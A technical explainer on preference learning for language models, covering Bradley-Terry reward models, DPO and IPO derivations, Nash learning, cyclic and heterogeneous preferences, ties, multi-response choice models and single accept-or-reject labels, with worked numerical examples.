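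Inflated gaps affect the next phase of training. Doubling all the scores leaves the ranking of responses unchanged, but it doubles the reward's weight relative to the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which has the same effect as halving β. Large gaps are also hard to estimate. Raising a predicted probability from 0.500 to 0.505 widens the gap by 0.02, while raising it from 0.990 to 0.995 widens it by 0.70. Sun and colleagues therefore advise comparing responses whose rewards are fairly close.

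Developers limit the growth in two main ways. The first is regularization, usually a penalty on large parameters rather than on extreme scores. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) adjusted the strength of this penalty until the loss on judgments kept out of training was between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which changes the predicted probability from σ(d) to 0.9σ(d) + 0.05. This limits the effect of careless clicks. When a label contradicts a gap of 5, the size of the loss gradient with respect to d falls from 0.99 to 0.11. When all the labels for a pair agree, the gap can still grow without limit.

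The second way is to stop training early. Lambert reports that developers most commonly go through the data only once. When Ouyang and colleagues split their rankings into separate pairs and shuffled them, their model overfit after even one pass, because each response from a ranking of nine appeared in eight training examples. They fixed this by using all the pairs from a ranking in a single update. This also saved computation, because the network processed each response only once.

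### From Atari games to language models

Christiano and colleagues applied this loss to deep reinforcement learning, training programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, usually within five seconds. They could also declare a tie, which counted as half a vote for each clip and pulled the gap towards zero. The two clips generally began in different situations, so they had no shared prompt whose contribution would cancel.

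With language models, it became standard to compare responses to the same prompt. Stiennon and colleagues collected about 65,000 comparisons, each between two summaries of the same Reddit post. People preferred summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter policy to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only been trained to imitate human summaries. Ouyang and colleagues then applied the same loss to many kinds of instructions.

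The loss remains the usual choice. In the November 2026 edition of his book, Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry reward model the most common type, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the underlying model as widely used. Neither gives the number of developers who use it, and Lambert notes that large technology companies often keep their leading research hidden.

Bradley-Terry reward models are now used alongside other sources of reward. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) combines a network that outputs a single score with a generative reward model, which writes out its judgment as text. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training an open language model, uses an existing Bradley-Terry reward model with 8 billion parameters in one stage and trains reasoning and coding in separate stages. It uses the scores cautiously because they are noisy and unbounded, and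 because a higher-scoring response is not always better.

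## Training the policy directly on pairs

Developers usually train a reward model only to train a policy with it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to skip the reward model. Its method, DPO, adjusts the policy's probabilities on a fixed set of pairs, so the policy doesn't have to generate new responses during training. DPO works because the reinforcement-learning objective, expected reward − β × KL, has an exact solution.

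### The best policy for a given reward

For a prompt x, the policy that maximizes this objective is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The formula takes each response's probability under the reference policy and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. The results no longer add up to 1, so the formula divides them by their total, the normalizing constant:

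Z(x) = the sum, over every possible response y, of π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

We can prove that π* is the best policy in three steps.

1. Divide the objective by β. It becomes the average of r(x, y) / β − log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's responses.
2. Combine the two terms into one logarithm, log(π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / π(y | x)). The top of this fraction equals Z(x) × π*(y | x), so the average is log Z(x) − KL(π ‖ π*).
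3. The policy cannot change log Z(x), and the divergence is never negative. The objective is therefore highest when the divergence is zero, which means π = π*. Its value is then β log Z(x).

The earlier example had two responses with rewards of 1 and 0, a reference policy that gave each response half the time, and a β of 2. The unnormalized values are 0.5 × exp(0.5) = 0.824 and 0.5 × exp(0) = 0.5, so Z(x) is 1.324. The best policy gives the better response 0.824 / 1.324 = 62% of the time.

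### Why Z(x) is impractical to compute

That example had only two possible responses, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^500 responses of 100 tokens, and Z(x) has a term for each.

Estimating Z(x) by sampling does not help much either. Z(x) is the average of exp(r / β) over the reference policy's responses, and the exponential makes rare, excellent responses dominate that average. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, calculate that a reasonable estimate takes about 10^40 samples when β is 0.1 and the rewards follow a standard normal distribution. Most of the average then comes from responses with rewards about ten standard deviations above the mean, and a sample of a few thousand will almost certainly include none of them.

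### How Z(x) cancels

DPO uses the formula for the best policy in reverse, to find the reward for which a given policy would be the best. Taking logarithms and solving for r gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The first term is the implicit reward. It is positive if the policy is more likely than the reference policy to give the response, and negative if it is less likely. The second term is the same for every response to the prompt, so it is a prompt term.

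Suppose that an annotator prefers response A to response B. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between their rewards:

r(x, A) − r(x, B)

= [β log(π*(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)) **+ β log Z(x)**] − [β log(π*(B | x) / π_ref(B | x)) **+ β log Z(x)**]

= β log(π*(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)) − β log(π*(B | x) / π_ref(B | x))

The two copies of β log Z(x) cancel. DPO then puts the policy in training, π, in place of π* and applies the usual loss for pairs:

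loss = −log σ(β log(π(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)) − β log(π(B | x) / π_ref(B | x)))

Because this term cancels, DPO needs little compute. The loss contains only four probabilities, which the policy and the reference policy can calculate by processing each response once. Developers can calculate the reference policy's probabilities before training starts. The term also cancels when people rank several responses to a prompt, and *LatentCP-DPO* (2026) uses the same implicit reward for rankings.

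DPO doesn't need the prompt term c(x), which same-prompt pairs leave undetermined. Adding c(x) to every response's reward multiplies Z(x) by exp(c(x) / β), which raises β log Z(x) by exactly c(x), so the implicit reward stays the same. Rafailov and colleagues call rewards equivalent if they differ only by a prompt term, and DPO in effect uses the one reward in each equivalent family for which Z(x) is 1.

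In the DPO paper's test on summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries over human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for summaries from a policy trained with PPO. The models had at most 6 billion parameters.

### A worked example

Suppose A is the cold-water answer about the wine stain, B is the hot-wash answer, and β is 0.1. Whole responses normally have far smaller probabilities than those below, but the loss depends only on the ratio of each probability to the reference policy's.

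| | A (preferred) | B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the reference policy | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Probability under the policy | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Ratio | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Log of the ratio | 0.405 | −0.693 |
| Implicit reward | 0.041 | −0.069 |

The gap between the implicit rewards is 0.110, which implies a probability of σ(0.110) = 52.7% that the annotator will choose A and gives a loss of 0.640. Training starts with the policy equal to the reference policy, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a loss of 0.693.

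The gradient increases log π(A | x) and decreases log π(B | x), both with weight β × (1 − σ(gap)), which is 0.047 here. A reward model's scores receive the same weight without the factor β. Rafailov and colleagues found that the policy's text could degenerate without this weighting.

If three-quarters of annotators preferred A, the best gap would be log 3, or 1.10, as for a reward model. Since β is 0.1, the odds of A against B would have to be 3^10, or 59,049, times as high as under the reference policy. For responses of 100 tokens, a modest change to each token would be enough, such as making each token of A about 5.6% more likely and each token of B about 5.3% less likely.

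The number β in the loss also reflects how noisy people's judgments are. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) points out that the usual derivation assumes a standard amount of noise. If the noise is s times as large, people choose A with probability σ((r(x, A) − r(x, B)) / s), and β equals the penalty divided by s. A β of 0.1 could therefore mean a penalty of 0.1 with standard noise or 0.2 with twice the noise.

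### What the loss does not control

In the table, the loss has fallen even though the policy is still more likely to give B than A. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) objects that DPO rewards improvement over the reference policy rather than agreement with people. It concludes that DPO is equivalent to reinforcement learning only if the best policy gives the preferred response more often than the other.

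But the derivation does not need that condition. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that both methods have the same best policy whenever the best-fitting rewards are finite. Yang and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning can also leave B more likely than A. With a reward gap of 1.10 and β at 0.1, this happens if the reference policy gives B more than 59,049 times as often as A, which is possible because the probabilities of long responses can differ by many orders of magnitude. Their objection is better understood as a warning about the KL penalty, which both methods share.

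The loss can also fall while the preferred response becomes less likely. If the policy gave both A and B a probability of 0.01, A would be half as likely as under the reference policy, but B would be one-eighth as likely. The loss would be 0.626, lower than in the table. Any factor that multiplies both probabilities cancels, just as Z(x) does, so the loss doesn't depend on where the lost probability goes. Matrenok and colleagues warn that this probability can shift to responses that are not in the data.

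The proof by Azar and colleagues also assumes that training can reach any policy, which is not true of a real network. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares implicit rewards with ordinary reward models. The two can share the same data, loss and starting model, and differ only in how they calculate the score. Implicit rewards still tended to be less accurate on new kinds of text, because they relied more on superficial cues in individual tokens.

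### Unanimous preferences

When everyone prefers A to B, the best-fitting reward gap between them is infinite. This inflates a reward model's scores, but in DPO the policy's own probabilities determine the gap, so an infinite gap in implicit reward requires the policy to give B a probability of zero, whatever the value of β. A larger β means the policy needs to move less from the reference policy to produce a given finite gap, but no finite movement produces an infinite one. Azar and colleagues conclude that the pull towards the reference policy weakens as preferences approach unanimity and disappears when they reach it.

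Pairs with a single judgment always look unanimous, and pairs with several often do. If 80% of people prefer A and three people chosen at random judge the pair, all three will choose A 51% of the time.

Azar and colleagues demonstrated the problem using three possible responses and three comparisons, in which A beat B, B beat C and A beat C. After 18,000 training steps, DPO's policy almost always produced A at every β they tried.

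They argue that the two-stage method is safer in practice because regularizing the reward model keeps the gap finite, so the KL penalty can still constrain the policy during reinforcement learning. DPO has no separate reward model to regularize. Developers can still stop training early, but then how far the policy moves depends on the number of training steps as well as β.

### A squared loss with a finite target

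In identity preference optimization (IPO), Azar and colleagues instead define the reward of a response as the probability that people prefer it to a response sampled from the policy that generated the data. This probability can't exceed 1, so even unanimous preferences can't overwhelm the KL penalty.

The best policy has the same form as before, with this probability in place of r(x, y), and its normalizing constant cancels for the same reason. The loss for each pair becomes

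(log(π(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)) − log(π(B | x) / π_ref(B | x)) − 1 / (2β))²

Multiplying the terms inside the brackets by β shows that the target for the implicit reward gap is 0.5. DPO's loss always falls as the gap widens, but IPO's loss rises once the gap passes 0.5, so training reduces any gap above 0.5.

IPO and DPO differ most clearly when there are two possible responses, A and B, which the reference policy gives equally often, and everyone prefers A. Against a random draw from the two, A wins three-quarters of the time, counting a comparison with itself as half a win, and B wins one-quarter. IPO's best policy therefore gives A with probability σ(0.5 / β), which is 99.3% when β is 0.1, 62% when β is 1 and 52.5% when β is 5. DPO's best policy gives A 100% of the time at all three values of β.

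Moving from strong to unanimous agreement also affects IPO less than DPO. For one pair on its own, with β at 0.1, the best difference between the two log ratios under IPO is 2.5 if 75% of people prefer A and 5 if everyone does. Under DPO, the best difference rises from 11 to infinity.

A fixed target can be too small to reverse the reference policy's preference. With β at 0.1, fitting a unanimous pair perfectly raises the odds of A against B by a factor of exp(5), or about 148. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that the policy will still favour B if the reference policy favoured it by more than that.

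Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems with a few possible responses. *Proximal Preference Optimization* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares IPO with DPO on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. IPO stayed closer to the reference policy than DPO (a divergence of 0.87 per token against 1.13) but ranked fewer new pairs correctly (49% against 56%). This is weak evidence about either loss, because the comparison used only 400 training pairs and 100 test pairs, and the paper's citation for IPO is to a different method with the same initials.

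### With one response, Z(x) remains

DPO and IPO both need a second response to the same prompt. With only one, the equation is still

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

but there is no second log Z(x) to subtract. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, a paper on learning from single labels, describe the implicit reward of the best policy as the true reward shifted by an amount that depends on the prompt. Richemond and colleagues treat this amount, β log Z(x), as the value of the prompt. It is high when the reference policy already tends to give good responses.

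Suppose β is 1 and two responses to different prompts both have a reward of 2. The first prompt is easy, and everything the reference policy writes for it has a reward of 2. Then β log Z(x) is also 2, and the implicit reward of the response should be zero, because there is nothing to improve. The second prompt is hard, and the reference policy gives a response with a reward of 2 only 10% of the time. Its other responses have a reward of 0. β log Z(x) is then 0.49, so the implicit reward should be 1.51, and the best policy gives the good response 45% of the time. A user might give both responses a thumbs-up, but only the second should become more likely, by a factor of 4.5.

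## Where the pairwise assumptions fail

Reward models and DPO both rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, which assumes that one score per response can explain everyone's choices. Real choices violate this assumption in several ways. Researchers have proposed fixes, but most need more computation, or labels more detailed than an ordinary pairwise comparison.

### Preferences that form a cycle

Suppose people prefer response A to B 60% of the time, B to C 60% of the time and C to A 60% of the time. No scores can reproduce this cycle, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. If every pair appears equally often, each response wins half of its comparisons, so the maximum likelihood fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Its loss is 0.693, no better than guessing, while the real probabilities would give 0.673.

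A group can have cyclic preferences even if none of its members do. Suppose 40% of annotators choose at random and the rest divide equally between the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three rankings put A above B, two put B above C and two put C above A, so each of these preferences gets 60% of the choices, 40% from the annotators with rankings and 20% from those choosing at random.

A single judge can also produce a cycle by switching criteria. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) builds such test cases from UltraFeedback, a dataset with separate ratings for qualities like honesty and helpfulness. The judge might prefer response A to B for honesty, B to C for helpfulness, and C to A for honesty.

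Statisticians distinguish two degrees of consistency. Suppose A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least half the time too. Strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least as often as A beats B and as often as B beats C. Fang and colleagues point out that the Bradley-Terry model always satisfies the strong condition, so preferences can contradict the model without forming a cycle. Here is an example, with equal numbers of comparisons for each pair:

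| Pair | Actual preference | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 75% | 62% |
| B over C | 75% | 62% |
| A over C | 60% | 73% |

The fit puts the responses in the right order, but it treats the most evenly matched pair as the most one-sided.

### How often cycles occur

Several recent studies measure how often language models acting as judges produce cycles. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) asked three models to compare long answers to the same question. They put each comparison to the model three times and took the majority verdict. They left out sets of three answers in which the first two verdicts already ruled out a cycle. In the remaining sets, GPT-4o produced cycles 4.7% of the time, Llama 4 12.2% and Gemini 2.5 15.3%. Random verdicts would have produced them half the time. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports 10.8% for a small Llama 3 model on two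 other datasets.

More capable models seem to be more consistent. Across 20 models, *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) finds a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the probability of a cycle. Some of the cycles come from position bias, the tendency to favour an option because of where it appears. Without the six most biased models, the correlation weakens to −0.60.

These rates do not show how often the underlying probabilities form a cycle, because noise produces cycles too. In the earlier example with strengths of 6, 2 and 1, people follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. If one person judges each of the three pairs, the three verdicts still form a cycle one time in seven. Distinguishing real cycles from noise takes many judgments of every pair among three or more responses. Most paired data has only two responses per prompt, so it cannot reveal cycles. Psychologists have long debated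 whether individual people have cyclic preferences.

### Finding a policy that no other beats

One repair is to give each response more than one number. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* proposes a general preference model that does this. In its simplest form, response i has two numbers, a_i and b_i, and the log-odds that people prefer i to j are

a_i b_j − b_i a_j

Swapping the two responses reverses the sign, as it should. If b is 1 for every response, the formula becomes a_i − a_j, the Bradley-Terry model. But if we plot each response as the point (a, b) and space three responses equally around a circle of radius 0.68 centered at the origin, each beats the next 60% of the time, forming a cycle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) develops this idea by separating the part of people's preferences that a single score can represent from the cyclic part.

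*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces scores with a preference model that takes a prompt and two responses and outputs the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. The model needs no prompt term because it never scores a response on its own.

Munos and colleagues propose a training goal that doesn't require scores. They look for a policy whose responses people prefer at least half the time, on average, to those of any other policy. They treat this as a game between two policies, in which a policy wins if people prefer its response. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only its own. In the 60% cycle, the equilibrium policy gives A, B and C a third of the time each. A policy that always gave A would lose 60% of its comparisons with one that always gave C.

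The Nash policy can differ sharply from reward maximization when three groups of people each have one firm preference and are otherwise indifferent. Suppose 32% of people prefer B to A, 34% prefer A to C and 34% prefer C to B. A then has the highest Bradley-Terry score, so maximizing reward without a KL penalty produces A every time. If the first group were slightly larger than the other two, the reward-maximizing policy would switch entirely to B. The Nash policy produces A and B 34% of the time each and C 32%, and these shares change only gradually with the size of the groups. Its varied answers suit questions of taste better than questions where users expect the same answer every time.

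The full method also includes a KL penalty for each player, which guarantees exactly one equilibrium. During training, the policy generates one response and an opponent generates another, and the reward is the preference model's probability that the policy's response is preferred. The opponent is a blend of the current policy and the reference policy, so developers don't have to store earlier versions.

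In a summarization test, a large language model preferred the best Nash variant 60% of the time over a policy trained on a reward model. Another variant, trained only against the starting policy, won 15% of the time. The researchers caution that this does not show that either approach is better, because the reward model and the preference model may differ in quality. Preference models also take more computation to choose among many responses. Comparing every pair among 500 responses takes 124,750 evaluations, while scoring each one with a reward model takes 500.

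### When groups want different things

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is. They prove that when there is hidden context, a fitted Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by Borda count, a measure from voting theory. In this setting, it is the average probability that people prefer a response to the other responses in the comparisons.

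The proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* starts from a result Zermelo found for tournaments. In the best-fitting model, each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. Against a fixed set of opponents, a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the response with the higher actual win rate must have the higher score. IPO uses this kind of win rate directly as its reward.

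This makes the ranking depend on what else is in the data. Suppose students ask a chatbot how to pay for university, and 60% of them come from high-income families. The table shows how useful each response is to each group, and every student chooses the response that is more useful to them. The Pell Grant, which also appears in an example by Siththaranjan and colleagues, is US government aid for low-income students.

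| Response | High-income students (60%) | Low-income students (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Savings tips | 3 | 1 |
| Pell Grant | 2 | 10 |
| Private loans | 2.5 | 0 |
| Student jobs | 1 | 5 |

In a direct comparison, 60% of students prefer the savings tips to the grant answer, regardless of which other response is in the data. If the only other response is the one about loans, the savings tips win 80% of their comparisons and the grant answer wins 40%, so the Bradley-Terry model scores the savings tips higher. If the other response is about jobs instead, the savings tips win 60% and the grant answer wins 70%, so the grant answer scores higher. The model then predicts that 58% of students prefer the grant answer to the savings tips, although only 40% do.

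Adding paraphrases can have the same effect. With all four responses in the data, the savings tips lead the grant answer by 73% to 60%. If we add two rewordings of the jobs answer, the grant answer leads by 76% to 68%. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* warns that such near-duplicates are common among responses sampled from a language model. It adds that Borda counts tend to favour responses that everyone finds acceptable over those that some people love and others dislike, which could make a model bland.

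The grant answer is the most useful on average, at 5.2 compared with 2.2 for the savings tips. But the students' choices would be the same if the grant answer's value to low-income students were 6 instead of 10. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves more generally that, without information about the annotators, pairwise comparisons cannot determine which response has the highest average reward. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) notes that sorting people into groups by their choices is hopeless when each user may supply only one comparison.

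Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences. A high-income student who wanted the savings tips to score higher could lower the grant answer's win rate by claiming to prefer the jobs answer to it.

Their solution is a model that predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. They tested it on data that combined judgments favouring helpful answers with judgments favouring refusals of harmful requests. The model detected where the two goals conflicted. Judging responses by the low end of their range also made it much less likely to favour responses that comply with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. A wide range reveals disagreement, but developers still have to decide whose preference to follow.

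Mixture models instead fit several sets of Bradley-Terry scores and estimate how common each set is. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies one to language models' choices and finds that apparent cycles can come from a mixture of consistent rankings, which the model recovers. Such models can represent the 60% cycle, but Fang and colleagues call them notoriously difficult to analyse. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that contradictory preferences are also a reason to consider single labels.

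### Ties and degrees of preference

A forced choice records a near-tie and an overwhelming preference in the same way. *DPL* (Nath, Volozin and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 rated the two responses about equally in roughly 17% of UltraFeedback pairs. Even when annotators give more detail, developers may not use it. Llama 3's annotators could rate a response as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better than the other. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) points out that training treated the first two ratings as the same and discarded pairs with the other two.

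They propose turning each answer into a number z between 0 and 1. A clear preference for the first response counts as 1, a slight preference as 0.75 and a tie as 0.5. If d is the first response's score minus the second's, the loss is

−z log σ(d) − (1 − z) log σ(−d)

Christiano and colleagues count a tie as half a vote for each side, which is a special case of using fractional labels. With a label of 0.75, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is 1.10, so a single record doesn't push the gap towards infinity as a label of 1 would.

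The method assumes that the labels for a pair average to the share of people who prefer the first response. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would agree. Annotators then have to predict other people's opinions as well as give their own.

A test of the method compared two small reward models trained on the same pairs, one with more detailed labels than the other. The table shows how often each model ranked pairs correctly on RewardBench, a separate benchmark for reward models.

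| Labels in training | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

On new pairs from the training dataset, labels with five levels improved accuracy by less than half a point over labels with two. A larger reward model generated all the labels, and the researchers sampled them so that their average was correct. Human annotators may be less well calibrated.

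In a second test, the number of pairs stayed constant while the share of ties varied. Accuracy on RewardBench showed no consistent trend between 0% and 75% ties. When every pair was a tie, accuracy fell below 50%, because a model can fit that data perfectly by giving every response the same score.

Another option is to predict ties explicitly. In the 1967 Rao-Kupper model, the first response wins outright with probability σ(d − log λ), where λ is at least 1. If λ is 2, two equally good responses tie a third of the time. Liu and colleagues consider this unnecessary for a reward model, which has to guide training and, unlike a football model, doesn't need to forecast ties.

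*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) changes the reward model's output instead of its labels. The model gives each response a probability for every rating from 1 to 9. Training on pairs raises the probability that the preferred response gets the higher rating. Replacing this loss with the Bradley-Terry loss lowered performance by 1.1% to 2.1% across the paper's benchmarks.

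Developers can also label individual responses as good, normal or bad, and training then steers the model's ratings towards 7–9, 4–6 or 1–3 respectively. In a test on role-playing conversations, a Bradley-Terry model with margins scored 67.9% overall, and the rating model scored 68.1%. Adding the quality labels raised the rating model's score to 70.2%, a much larger gain than switching from Bradley-Terry to ratings had produced. The labels indicate how good a response is in absolute terms, which pairwise comparisons cannot determine, but someone has to judge each response separately. For general topics, the researchers used coarse labels from an AI system, and the gains were inconsistent.

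### Choosing from more than two responses

Annotators can also choose the best of several responses, or rank their top few. Luce's rule gives the probability of a ranking by treating it as a series of choices, each made from the remaining responses. If A, B and C have strengths of 6, 2 and 1, the probability of ranking A first and B second is 6/9 × 2/3, or 44%.

Luce's rule assumes that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what other options are available. The standard counterexample in economics is a commuter who is equally likely to travel by car or by red bus. If the city adds a blue bus, the rule predicts that the commuter will drive only a third of the time, although the new bus should mainly take passengers from the red one.

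The bus problem can also occur with responses. Suppose people are evenly divided between a short answer and a long one, and we add a paraphrase of the long answer. People might choose the short answer 50% of the time and each long version 25%. Luce's rule would then imply that the short answer is twice as strong as either long version and would win 67% of direct comparisons against either one, when it actually wins half. More flexible models let similar options share some of their noise, but then developers must estimate how similar the options are.

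Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, adapt DPO to choices from larger sets. They compare Luce's rule with a model in which the choice probabilities depend only on how the available responses rank. Under this alternative, the odds between two responses can depend on which others are available. For example, if each step down the ranking divides the probability of being chosen by 3, the odds of A against C are 3 to 1 when only those two are available and 9 to 1 when B is also available and ranks between them.

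Their tests used a reward model's judgments instead of people's. After training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, they measured how often another language model preferred its answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo:

| Training method | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on pairs | 40.2% | 41.2% |
| Luce's rule, top two of five | 47.7% | 40.1% |
| Order only, pairs | 48.7% | 39.3% |
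| Order only, top two of five | 53.0% | 42.0% |

The order-only model did better with pairs than Luce's rule did with rankings, so much of the improvement comes from the choice model rather than the richer data. The improvement also nearly disappears after the adjustment for length. Ranking more than the top two responses did not help on this measure. Training took 3.5 hours with sets of five and 2.3 hours with pairs.

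### When the right order is enough

Many of these failures matter less if a reward model only has to pick the best response to a prompt. That requires the correct order, which Sun and colleagues call order consistency, but not accurate probabilities. In the example where A beat C only 60% of the time, all three predictions were wrong, but A still had the highest score and would have been selected.

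This defence does not cover every case. A cycle has no right order, and in the student example the order depended on which other responses were in the data. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gaps. In the example without a cycle, the fitted gap between A and C is 0.99, while the actual 60% preference for A corresponds to 0.41. With β at 0.1, the fitted gap makes the best policy's odds of giving A rather than C about 340 times higher than a gap of 0.41 would.

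Reward gaps can also be too small. *To Go Far, Go Together* (Kim and Choi, 2026) cites research showing that a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still be hard to train a policy with. If nearly all of a policy's responses receive almost the same reward, the rewards provide little information about which responses to make more likely.

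## What a single accept-or-reject label reveals

A person who judges a single response compares it with their own standard, which the label does not record. What we can infer about the response from the label depends on what we know about that standard.

### A comparison with an unseen rival

Suppose a person who reads response y to prompt x accepts it with probability

P(accept) = σ(r(x, y) − t)

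A person's acceptance threshold on a prompt, t, is the reward at which they are equally likely to accept or reject a response. They accept 73% of responses one unit above the threshold and 27% of responses one unit below it. Thresholds vary by person and by prompt. An accountant may expect more from an answer about tax than a student does, and the same student may forgive a weak joke but not a wrong filing deadline.

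This is the Bradley-Terry formula with t in place of a second response's score. The derivation from Gumbel noise also applies if the person's impressions of the response and the standard both contain such noise. The standard might be the answer the person expected, or the one a web search would have given them. Every record implicitly compares the response with a standard that the record doesn't identify, and the standard's score can change from one record to the next. Hamilton and colleagues describe the equivalence from the other direction, treating a comparison of two items as a test of one item, with the test's difficulty equal to the other item's strength.

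Adding the same amount to r and t changes no probability, so the labels can determine only r − t. If everyone who sends a given prompt has the same threshold, −t is a prompt term, and it does not cancel in the probability of a single label. A high acceptance rate can therefore mean a good response or a low threshold.

### Exam questions and supermarket shelves

Psychologists have used the same formula to score tests since about 1960. *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology* (Rasch, 1961) gives each person an ability a and each question an easiness e, both positive numbers. The probability of a correct answer is ae / (1 + ae), which equals σ(log a − d), where d = −log e is the question's difficulty. For accept-or-reject labels, the response corresponds to the test-taker and the threshold to the question's difficulty.

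In *Random pairing MLE for estimation of item parameters in Rasch model*, Yang and Ma (2024) describe the Rasch model as a Bradley-Terry model with two groups, people and items, in which every comparison is between a person and an item. A match between two chess clubs has the same structure, because clubmates never play each other.

Rasch wanted to compare questions without knowing the abilities of the people who answered them. His model allows this because each person's total number of correct answers can replace their ability in the calculation. In Rasch's set-up, everyone answers every question, so differences in ability affect all the questions alike. But chatbot users each judge different responses, usually to prompts nobody else has sent.

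Economists apply the formula to shoppers who may leave without buying. Nevo (2000), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Estimation of Random-Coefficients Logit Models of Demand*, calls this option the outside good and sets its utility to zero, as is standard. If a shop sells one product with utility u, a shopper buys it with probability exp(u) / (1 + exp(u)), which is σ(u). Accepting a response is like buying that product, with u equal to r − t.

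Nevo points out that in a model without an outside good (the option of buying none of the products), raising all prices by the same amount would not change the quantities people buy. Likewise, making two responses worse by the same amount does not change how often people choose one over the other, but people who judge each response on its own would reject both more often.

### A strict judge and a lenient judge

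The table shows how often two people with different thresholds accept two responses to the same prompt.

| | Strict person (t = 1) | Lenient person (t = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Better response (r = 0.5) | 38% | 82% |
| Worse response (r = 0) | 27% | 73% |

Each person accepts the better response more often than the worse one. But if the strict person judges only the better response and the lenient person judges only the worse one, the acceptance rates are 38% for the better response and 73% for the worse one. A developer who assumed a threshold of zero for everyone would estimate rewards of −0.5 and 1.0, and wrongly conclude that the worse response was far better. Collecting more labels in the same way would make this conclusion look more certain.

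Random assignment would correct the order. If each response went to an equal mix of strict and lenient people, they would accept the better one 60% of the time and the worse one 50% of the time. The gap in log-odds would be 0.40 instead of the true 0.50, because averaging over different thresholds flattens the curve.

Developers can randomize which response a user sees, but not which prompts users write. Differences between people can average out when many people send the same prompt, or when strict and lenient people ask similar things. Differences between prompts, such as stricter standards for tax questions, do not average out this way.

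### Turning two labels into a comparison

The threshold does cancel if one person judges two responses to the same prompt independently, with the same t, and accepts exactly one. We can find in three steps the probability that the accepted response is the first.

1. The person accepts the first response and rejects the second with probability σ(r₁ − t) × (1 − σ(r₂ − t)). This equals exp(r₁ − t) / D, where D = (1 + exp(r₁ − t)) × (1 + exp(r₂ − t)).
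2. The person rejects the first and accepts the second with probability exp(r₂ − t) / D.
3. Dividing the first probability by the sum of the two cancels both D and exp(−t). The result is exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)), which is σ(r₁ − r₂).

This is the Bradley-Terry probability for a direct comparison. With the two responses and two people from the previous table, the possible outcomes have these probabilities:

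| | Strict person | Lenient person |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts only the better response | 27.6% | 22.0% |
| Accepts only the worse response | 16.7% | 13.3% |
| Accepts both | 10.2% | 59.8% |
| Rejects both | 45.5% | 4.9% |
| Better response's share when exactly one is accepted | 62% | 62% |

Andrich (1978), in *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling*, uses this result from Rasch to connect test scoring with Thurstone's comparisons. The experiment's design removes the person's overall level in a paired comparison, but with separate labels the level disappears only in the calculation, and only when the two verdicts differ. Andrich notes that two identical verdicts give no information about which item is higher. The strict person gives different verdicts 44% of the time and the lenient person 35%. Someone with a threshold of −5, who accepts almost everything,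 would give different verdicts only about 1% of the time.

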